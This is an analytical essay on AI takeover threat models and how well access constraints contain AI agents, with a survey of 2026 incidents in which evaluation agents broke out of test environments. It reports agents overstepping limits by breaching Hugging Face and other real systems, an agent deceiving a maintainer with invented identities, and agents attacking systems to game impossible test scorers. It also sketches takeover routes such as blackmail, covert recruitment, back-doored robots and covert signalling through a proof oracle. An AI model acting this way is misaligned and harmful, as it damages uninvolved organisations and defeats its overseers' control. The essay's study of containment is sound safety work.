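An AI could use blackmail to recruit people without paying them, and it might find a suitable secret if it could read somebody's email. An AI agent has already tried to pressure a software maintainer. Karnofsky imagines threats against political leaders and the heads of AI companies. But a victim of blackmail has a strong motive to get help, and every new demand adds to it. A threatened scientist could also secretly do the work badly, and an AI without its own access to the laboratory would struggle to check.

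Willing allies would be more dependable. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could honestly promise to treat their helpers well after taking power. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The protest surprised OpenAI's researchers, and the company soon brought the model back for paying subscribers. GPT-4o had won this loyalty just by flattering people, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smarter system could do if it tried. But those users took no risk in asking for the return of a product they enjoyed.

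A few people have lost more by acting on an AI's behalf. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He argued this publicly and lost his job. As far as anyone knows, LaMDA had no plan to recruit him. But Lemoine acted openly and thought he was preventing a wrong, which is very different from secretly helping to commit one.

Some people are willing to kill on a large scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and laboratories. Its biological attacks killed nobody, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. If a similar group formed today, an AI could supply expertise without having to persuade anybody to want mass murder. It is hard to guess how much difference that would make, because the cult's failures were partly practical.

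To lead a large movement, an AI would have to do more than advise a cult. Critics of takeover scenarios argue that conquerors such as Napoleon inspired loyalty through their presence and their victories, which would be hard for an AI to match through a screen. A human front man could supply the presence, but the AI would then depend on his loyalty. The usual reply is that many advisers have governed through a ruler. Some of them lost everything when the ruler stopped listening, so the history supports both sides.

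### Why Lee thinks a large project would fail

In *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, an essay for Understanding AI, Lee argues that intelligence alone can't control a world that runs on labour, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. In the discussion below the essay, someone cited the European conquest of North America as a victory for the more intelligent side. The reply was that the Europeans weren't more intelligent, that they brought guns and diseases, and that without modern tools they would have needed decades to make the guns.

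Lee rejects one claim in Karnofsky's essay, that AIs could develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. He argues that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would need a permit for a large factory in most developed countries, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. He also argues that the workers would realise they were building killer robots, and that some would tell the government.

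An empty Pacific island would avoid the officials, but the AI would have to build ports and airports there before factories, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops around the world could produce plenty of small arms, but Lee thinks they couldn't make the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. He concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

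*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, which Lee wrote for Understanding AI in late 2023, adds that developing new weapons would take trial and error and a lot of human help. Chess programs can work out the consequences of a move by computation alone, but inventors have to run experiments. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee thinks people won't help with such work unless they understand what they are doing and why. The armies and arms manufacturers that know the most about making weapons are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI.

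Lee put the point about trial and error to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that takes over with nanotechnology. Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer could choose structures that don't depend on precise measurements, much as Lego bricks click together without anybody measuring them. This is possible, but it relies on designs that nobody has seen. Other critics object more generally that such stories don't show how an AI would get from skill to power. They point out that even the United States took about fifteen years to get the F-35 fighter from its initial design to large-scale production. Defenders answer that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments, and that only one of its many possible inventions would have to work.

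Lee's claim that people need to understand what they are helping with is too strong. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But the project had the powers of a government at war, including censorship and control of whole towns, and Soviet spies still learned its secrets. An AI that tried to recruit people this way would have to keep its secret without those powers.

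### How many people have to know

The size of a project matters so much because any helper might talk. Suppose that each one has the same small chance *q* of telling somebody who then stops the project. If their decisions are independent, the chance that *n* helpers all keep the secret is

(1 − q)ⁿ

*The values of q in this table are invented.*

| Helpers who know | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 100 |
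|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | practically zero |

In this example, five accomplices could easily keep quiet, but 10,000 almost certainly couldn't. This supports Lee's argument about robot armies. It is much less reassuring about the laboratory route, for which Yudkowsky and Soares think a couple of assistants might be enough, or about renting servers, which might take only one person's signature.

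Recruiting people is itself risky, because those who refuse can tell others. If an AI has to ask a thousand people to find one accomplice, it runs roughly the risk in the table's third row before any work begins. It could reduce the risk by starting with innocent conversation and making the real request only to people who seemed receptive. Most people also just delete odd messages from strangers, and the police would struggle to find the few important reports among complaints about ordinary fraud.

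The formula counts only helpers who understand enough to be alarmed, so it leaves out a courier who delivers a sealed box and has nothing to report. For a small job, an AI could divide the work so that one contractor orders the supplies, another collects them and neither meets the person in the laboratory. But somebody would probably still have to handle the dangerous material, and a trained biologist would likely recognise it.

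A large project can also employ thousands of people without alarming them if it has a believable purpose. Lee's imaginary factory makes killer robots, so its workers get suspicious. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could instead work with people to manufacture ordinary robots that contain a back door, a hidden way for the AIs to take control. In 2026, when companies are competing to build humanoids, such a factory could get a permit, and its human chief executive could sincerely tell officials that it made warehouse robots. Engineers working on the control software might find the back door, but the other employees would see nothing suspicious to report.

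## How much safety can tight constraints give?

An AI can pay, trick or threaten people only if it can reach them, so tight enough limits on its access would prevent most of the harms described so far. A computer locked in a vault with no outside connection can't hire a technician or break into a power company, but it can't do anything useful either. How much safety people get from constraints therefore depends on how much useful work they will give up, and on whether the limits they set are the ones they intended.

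### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues suggest limiting an AI's deployment context, meaning where it works and what job it does there, as well as its affordances and permissions. If an army uses one AI to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets, a malfunction in the second is far more likely to kill someone. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and the surroundings are so complex and fast-moving that one failure could set off others before anyone could respond. They count essential infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself as high-stakes. For a few jobs, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse to use AI whatever the benefits and safeguards.

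The constraints on affordances and permissions follow the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule of computer security that each user or program should have only the access it needs for its task.

One practical advantage of this approach is that a company can take away an agent's payment card without knowing which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, or how good it would have to be at each. Researchers don't agree on either question. The company still has to consider ability, though, because the danger of any access depends on what the AI could do with it. Permission to run code adds little danger if the model can't program. Stix and colleagues' own checklist covers what each affordance would make possible given the AI's capabilities, and they recommend repeating the review whenever the owner switches to a more capable model.

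Stix and colleagues work through the example of an agent that manages somebody's inbox. The owner at first plans to let it browse the internet, read the calendar, open any file on the computer, download attachments, and read, send and delete emails. They remove the permissions the job doesn't need and narrow most of the rest. They mention a loss of usefulness only for the agent's memory, so the other losses in this table are inferences.

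| Planned access | Danger | Tighter version | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet browsing | Many possible actions that the job doesn't need | None | The agent can't look anything up |
| Deleting emails | Permanent loss of correspondence | Archiving only | Almost nothing |
| All files | The agent emails out a confidential document | One folder that only the owner can fill, or approval of every email | Extra work |
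| All received emails | It tells one person what another wrote | The current conversation only | It forgets earlier messages that matter |
| Full calendar | It reveals private appointments | Free and busy times only | It can't tell which meetings could move |
| Any attachment | It downloads malicious software | Small files of safer types, or none | The owner handles the others by hand |

The trimmed agent can still send emails, since that is its job. If it can write to any address, it can still try to hire, deceive or pressure people, so removing its web browser adds less safety than it seems to. Letting it write only to the owner's existing contacts would add more, but then it couldn't answer a new customer.

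Checking each permission separately isn't enough, because permissions combine. Reading private files and sending emails are each fairly safe on their own, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. Six permissions make 15 pairs to check and twenty make 190, and some dangers arise only when three or more permissions combine. To keep their example simple, Stix and colleagues also leave out attackers, who can hide instructions in an email for the agent to follow. That is a large omission for an agent whose job is to read messages from strangers.

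### A proof machine and an agent on a company network

Some systems could be far more constrained than this. Suppose a mathematician writes a theorem in a formal language, an AI with no network connection searches for a proof, and a separate program called a proof checker checks each step. The mathematician sees only "proved" or "no proof found". The AI's honesty hardly matters, because a sound checker rejects any false proof, even one that would convince a human reader.

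Such a machine could still do harm in a few ways:

- The checker might have a fault. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a file can contain programs that run while the computer is processing it, so a careless set-up would run the AI's own code on the checking machine. A safer set-up passes only the bare steps of the proof to a small, independent checker.
- The mathematician might state the wrong theorem. A flawless proof that a train's brakes obey a formula is no help if somebody copied the formula incorrectly.
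- The AI could choose which proofs to withhold, and so send a message through the pattern of its answers. But a thousand answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, and somebody would have to be looking for the message.
- A malicious user could ask whether a particular encryption method has a weakness. A "proved" would reveal that it does, though not how to exploit it.

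These risks are small compared with the ones an email account brings, and the work is valuable. Programmers already use machine-checked proofs to show that critical software does what its specification says. seL4, the core of an operating system, has under 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years. An AI that did this quickly could make a great deal of software harder to attack. However, mathematicians usually want to know *why* a theorem is true, which a one-word answer doesn't explain. Letting them read the proofs would make the machine much more useful, but they would then be reading thousands of pages written by the AI.

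Yudkowsky has discussed a similar system, which he calls a provability oracle. He thought that people might be able to build one safely, but he couldn't see how to use it to save the world. He holds it to this very high standard because he expects somebody else to build a dangerous AI, which a safe oracle would not prevent.

Suppose a company gives an agent a login and asks it to maintain the company's software. The agent reads code, repairs faults, installs new versions and sends messages to the staff, which is much of what a human engineer does. With the same login it could copy customer records, wipe the backups or hide a flaw in a program that thousands of customers will install. Stix and colleagues point out that if it could also open cloud accounts and manage passwords, it could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. A checker can't verify the agent's work as it would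 a proof, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmless change to a company's software.

The company could give the agent read-only access, so that it could find faults but an engineer would have to repair them. It could give the agent a separate copy of the system, where it could write and test repairs but not install them on the real one. Or it could give the agent full access and have a person approve every action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 300 actions a day and a person needs 90 seconds to understand each one. Approving them all would take seven and a half hours, so an engineer would spend the working day reading requests instead of writing software. If only one action in twenty needed approval, the work would take about 23 minutes, but safety would then depend on how well a rule picked out the dangerous actions.

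Most commercial interest is in systems like the second one. Keep The Future Human, an essay that calls for people not to build superintelligence, claims that restricted "Tool AI" could deliver almost everything people want, and that such tools are probably manageable in principle. This claim has some merit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been enormously useful to biologists without access to other systems. But it is safe mostly because it can do only one thing, not because someone has restricted a system that could do many. A company that wants an AI to run its accounts and repair its software would have to give it the access that makes an agent dangerous.

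### The case for controlling access

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known defence of control through access. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is far more advanced, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it.

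The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Companies and governments therefore have many opportunities to step in after a new ability is invented and before it does harm. Many of the limits on an AI's power also lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The newsletter concludes that people could control even an AI with the wrong goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

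Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege. They also mention circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when something goes outside its normal range, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. Most of these methods are older than modern AI, and they don't depend on understanding how a model works. If a bank requires two human signatures for a large transfer, the rule gives some protection whether the request comes from a clerk, a fraudster or an AI. Becoming ten times better at programming doesn't help an AI get the second signature, unless it can forge one or persuade someone to sign.

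Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But AI beat professional fundraisers in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Although the stakes there were too small to refute the prediction, the result is still discouraging for anyone who relies on a person's refusal as the last safeguard.

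The premise that risk begins with deployment also looks weaker after the summer of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the company had, in effect, deployed the model by giving it tools and a task. If so, deployment begins during the developer's internal testing, before any customer or regulator can set limits.

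The blogger oliviahelens makes a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a reasonable objection to the overall comparison, but it has little bearing on the case for control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept that case without accepting their forecast of slow economic change, and vice versa.

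### Limits that other developers ignore

A company's constraints on its own agents don't constrain a competitor's. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, but they don't propose to solve it by restricting who may have powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, they argue that models available to the public are at most a few months behind the leading ones. They see no physical obstacle to AI equivalent to the difficulty of enriching uranium for nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones, and they expect it would demand more powers as the technology advanced.

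It may be too hasty to dismiss physical obstacles, since so few firms can make the processors needed to train leading models. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Once somebody has published the weights, controls on processors come too late to stop other people from using that model.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect what an attacker would need or target. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, governments could track dangerous materials, and experts could find and fix flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools, free to download, have for years been better than unaided people at finding such flaws, and that defenders have made good use of them.

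Limits of this kind have a great advantage over rules inside one AI company, because a DNA supplier's checks apply to every order, whichever AI helped to write it. But they require thousands of institutions to act, whereas a limit on a model requires only its developer to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American government is bad at such coordination, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are still poorly defended. Many of the places that need protection against a reckless developer's AI therefore lack it.

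### How limits loosen

Companies can also abandon limits they once had. Stix and colleagues expect this even of companies that start out careful, because a more capable agent earns more when it has more access. Governments face a similar temptation if they think a rival's armed forces are putting fewer limits on AI. In the example of the software agent, the company pays someone every day to approve requests, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. After a year without incidents, the approvals will look like waste, even though the year would have looked the same whether the agent was harmless or the approvals were working.

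People may also loosen limits one request at a time. An agent that can ask for more access can do more for its user, but Stix and colleagues warn that the user may agree without thinking through the consequences. People sometimes click "allow" just to make a message go away. Stix and colleagues add that a very capable AI might manipulate people into agreeing.

A limit can also fail because somebody set it up incorrectly, as the AI Security Institute did in its hardest simulated network. In a 2019 case that didn't involve AI, an attacker got through a badly configured firewall at the American bank Capital One and copied the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States. The bank had also broken the principle of least privilege, because the firewall's account had permission to read stored files it didn't need.

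### What the undecidability theorem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Some people believe this mathematical result settles the question against constraints.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and checks what that program would do with its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if that program would stop, and stops if it would run forever. Given its own text, the contrary program would have to stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. That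 is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would give us Turing's impossible procedure. Take any program *Q* and any input *y*, and write a new program that does two things:

1. Run *Q* on *y*, sealed off so that this does no harm in itself.
2. If *Q* ever finishes, do something harmful.

The new program does harm exactly when *Q* stops. A detector that could always determine whether the new program was harmful could therefore always determine whether *Q* stops, which Turing proved impossible.

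Turing's theorem is correct, but it concerns a detector that must judge every possible program and never make a mistake or give up. A cautious checker can refuse whatever it can't show to be safe. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core. It rejects any program unless it can establish that the program will stop and will touch only the memory it is allowed to use, so it also rejects some harmless programs. Attackers have occasionally got past this checker, but through programming errors that people could repair, not because of the theorem.

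Many constraints work without predicting what the AI will do. The mathematician with the proof machine needn't know what the AI will compute, because only "proved" or "no proof found" can come out. A timer that cuts a computer's power after an hour stops every program on it, including those whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. The theorem's reasoning also isn't specific to superintelligence, since it applies to software in general, including software nobody considers dangerous.

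If the agent on the company network can write and run any code it likes, no automatic reviewer can approve everything harmless and block everything harmful. A real reviewer will sometimes block something harmless or let something harmful through, and the company has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

### What developers and governments required by late 2026

Under the main laws of 2026, developers had to assess and report risks, but they still made most decisions about what an AI could access. According to Stix and colleagues, California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with its AI Act treats loss of control as a risk that companies should assess and reduce. In the United States Senate, a bill from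 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill's definition of loss of control covers any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include many ordinary software faults.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. In August, after its model had reached external systems, the company said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. According to eWeek, it was also tightening its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models, and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.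 Stix and colleagues recommend these measures, but OpenAI adopted them on its own authority and could reverse them the same way.

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. He says the company will support state laws until Congress acts.

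The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limits. It urges regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose, so that incidents like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face are reported. A reporting duty can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it doesn't help the victims of the reported incident.

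Operators in other dangerous industries often have to argue that a system is safe before they use it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and a regulator or other reviewer can then challenge the weakest. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people.

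The quality of a safety case depends on the people who prepare and check it. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible assumed from the start that such an old and familiar aircraft was safe.

The proof machine's safety case could be fairly short. It would have to show that the checker was sound, that nothing except the two permitted answers could get out, and that the users' questions were harmless. The safety case for the agent on the company network would also have to show that the agent wouldn't misuse the access it needs, or that somebody would stop it in time. Stix and colleagues think it would be extraordinarily difficult to prove in advance that an AI will never malfunction, even if its aims were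 exactly right. A safety case only has to show that the system is "acceptably safe", which allows for some risk, but somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable when the possible harm includes a pandemic. If a model can break into other people's systems while its developer is still testing it, a safety case that is ready on the day of release also comes too late.

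## How have constraints held in practice?

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on real computer systems in ways their operators had not authorised. Most of the known cases happened in tests of hacking ability, in which a developer or evaluator tells an agent to break into a practice target and relies on outside limits to keep the attack there. In the most serious case, the agents broke through those limits. In several others, somebody had left a connection open by mistake or given the agents unrestricted internet access.

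### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work. It relied instead on a sealed environment with no direct internet access, though the agents could still install software through an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI wrote in an August technical report that the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service.

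The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

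OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI meant each of tens of thousands of agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another through the software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. At least one other agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

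The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI says they were searching for the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

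Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent's aim matters for predicting what such agents will do next, but it didn't change the emergency that Hugging Face's security team faced.

OpenAI had received warnings for two months. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the same service and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. After discovering that agents had taken administrator control of it, staff rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service went live. Axios' *OpenAI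 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of its timeline. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it had also reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

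OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, after an alert about a different set of intrusions. Agents had also taken administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research servers. One group of these agents, running on another unreleased model, reused keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the servers. By 23 July, its staff had reported that everything involving the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another little-used version and shut that down too.

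### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The models therefore had no barrier to break and needed only basic hacking techniques. Each was looking for a hidden piece of text on another machine, as the exercise required, but the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

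In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the made-up target. It took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that company to get further in. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Its lack of money slowed it down a little. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open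 an email account. All of them failed, but it then found an email provider that didn't require a number.

A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it determined that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic thinks this may mean more advanced models behave better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that.

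Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. An operational failure explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior".

A similar mistake affected OpenAI, a rival developer. The Record reports that Irregular misconfigured a test environment, which let an OpenAI model reach the internet and compromise a website that shared a name with its target. Irregular says that none of these incidents involved an escape from a sandbox or sophisticated hacking. But they show that one supplier's errors can undo the precautions of two competing companies.

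### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had a similar case in the same month, although it had left the internet connection open on purpose. It wanted agents to have the same conditions as a capable human attacker, so it also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It ran seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

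Two of the actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest came from Mythos 5. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models never did in their 44 runs. These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

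In the worst incident, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of other code from the agent and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

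The software developer Simon Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't say how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with safety training. A human tester would hardly need to be told not to deceive volunteers with invented colleagues, and AISI had evidently expected that the agents wouldn't need to be told either.

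Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that implied no permitted solution existed. These instructions may have pushed them towards worse methods, much as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. But they can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Later cases

In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The task was to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, supposedly from a collection owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. About 40 agents searched Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private marking records, and some posed as its staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian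 account based on reporting by BleepingComputer.

Epoch AI noticed and gave the agents a harmless target and a hotline for writing to its employees. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the target and 487 messages. When researchers moved the experiment to a private copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Since Trajectory Labs designed the task to provoke extreme persistence, the case is poor evidence about how often agents do such things under normal instructions. But it does show that a realistic replica may not be enough to contain an agent.

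A smaller case arose in ordinary office work in November. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, which required one access token. The file with the token also contained passwords for live systems, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The finding comes from NordLayer, a security company with an interest in publicising such leaks. The case was still a familiar breach of the principle of least privilege, because the assistant had access to passwords it didn't need.

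80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists other incidents from the autumn, involving a German wiki, a gym-booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, and says that none did significant damage. Before these, METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

| Case | Limit meant to hold | State of the limit | Time until someone noticed | Harm | What ended it |
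|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Sealed environment, no direct internet access | Overcome | Hugging Face: two days at most. OpenAI: nine days after the break-in | Stolen passwords, private code and some internal data | Many runs finished, then Hugging Face cut off access |
| OpenAI's own research servers, July | Same environment and internal access controls | Overcome | Ten days after the first attempts | Administrator control of some servers, no effect on customer data | OpenAI stopped the tests and rebuilt the servers |
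| Anthropic's tests, from April | No internet access | Wrongly set up | Up to about three months | Three organisations breached, malicious code run on 15 systems | One model stopped itself, and the registry removed the package |
| AISI's tests, July | A list of permitted targets, with no technical limit on internet use | Absent | Up to three days | None found | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert |
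| Epoch AI's website, October | Later, a private copy of the site | Absent at first, then overcome | While it was happening | Probing of a live site | Blocks on direct access, though agents then tried other routes |
| Office coding assistant, reported November | Need for only one token | Absent | Up to three weeks | Passwords sent to an outside service | The assistant reported its own leak |

### How common and how serious the failures were

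None of the cases in the table came near a catastrophe. The victims lost passwords, some data and working time, which is far below even the threshold in California's law. All of these cases would probably count as deviations, the mildest class on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

80,000 Hours warns that the attack could have been far more damaging if the agents had chosen a more important target with weaker security, such as a hospital or a bank. The agents plausibly had the skills for this, but they went to Hugging Face because they expected to find something there that would help them pass a test, and most hospitals have nothing like that. An agent would attack a hospital only if a user ordered it to, if the hospital's records would help with its task, or if it was mistaken about whose system it was attacking. Such a mistake isn't far-fetched, since a coincidence of names first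 led Opus 4.7 to attack its victim.

It is hard to say how often such failures occur. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 come to one in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but the two don't measure the same thing. Every agent in AISI's tests had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted all the runs in which a model *could* have got access, and most of those models may never have had an open connection. At OpenAI, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face out of the tens of thousands launched, which is between 0.7% and 3.5%. However, those agents had recruited one another, so they were closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones.

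There is no comparable figure for ordinary use. According to Arent, who took notes at OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company reviewed more than 7 billion records of agents' work after the attack. The tiny number from dividing 700 by 7 billion would be meaningless, because almost none of those agents were taking the hacking test.

The known cases are also only the ones that somebody found. Anthropic discovered its break-ins because a competitor's scandal prompted it to check, and neither of the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. AISI detected unusual traffic through monitoring that it hadn't designed to watch the test. An agent that stole a few passwords more quietly might go undetected.

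There is good reason not to apply these rates to commercial products, because the safeguards were switched off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions its customers use, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These are the companies' own findings, made after the event, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary, but such safeguards probably make some difference.

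Filters protect people only where companies use them. Developers often test their newest models without filters before release, to find out what the models can do. During those tests, outsiders depend on containment alone, and they have no say in how good it is. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an OpenAI test. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test either, and had no reason to expect pressure from a government institute's software.

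Several limits did hold. The agents in AISI's tests didn't try to break out of the environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. Anthropic's tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. Some of the OpenAI agents' attempts to widen their access at Hugging Face also failed. The companies found no sign of an agent with a long-term plan of its own. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal other than the one in its evaluation, and OpenAI attributes the July attack to agents trying to solve their tests. The incidents are good evidence that constraints fail, but they give little reason to think an AI would use such a failure to seek power.

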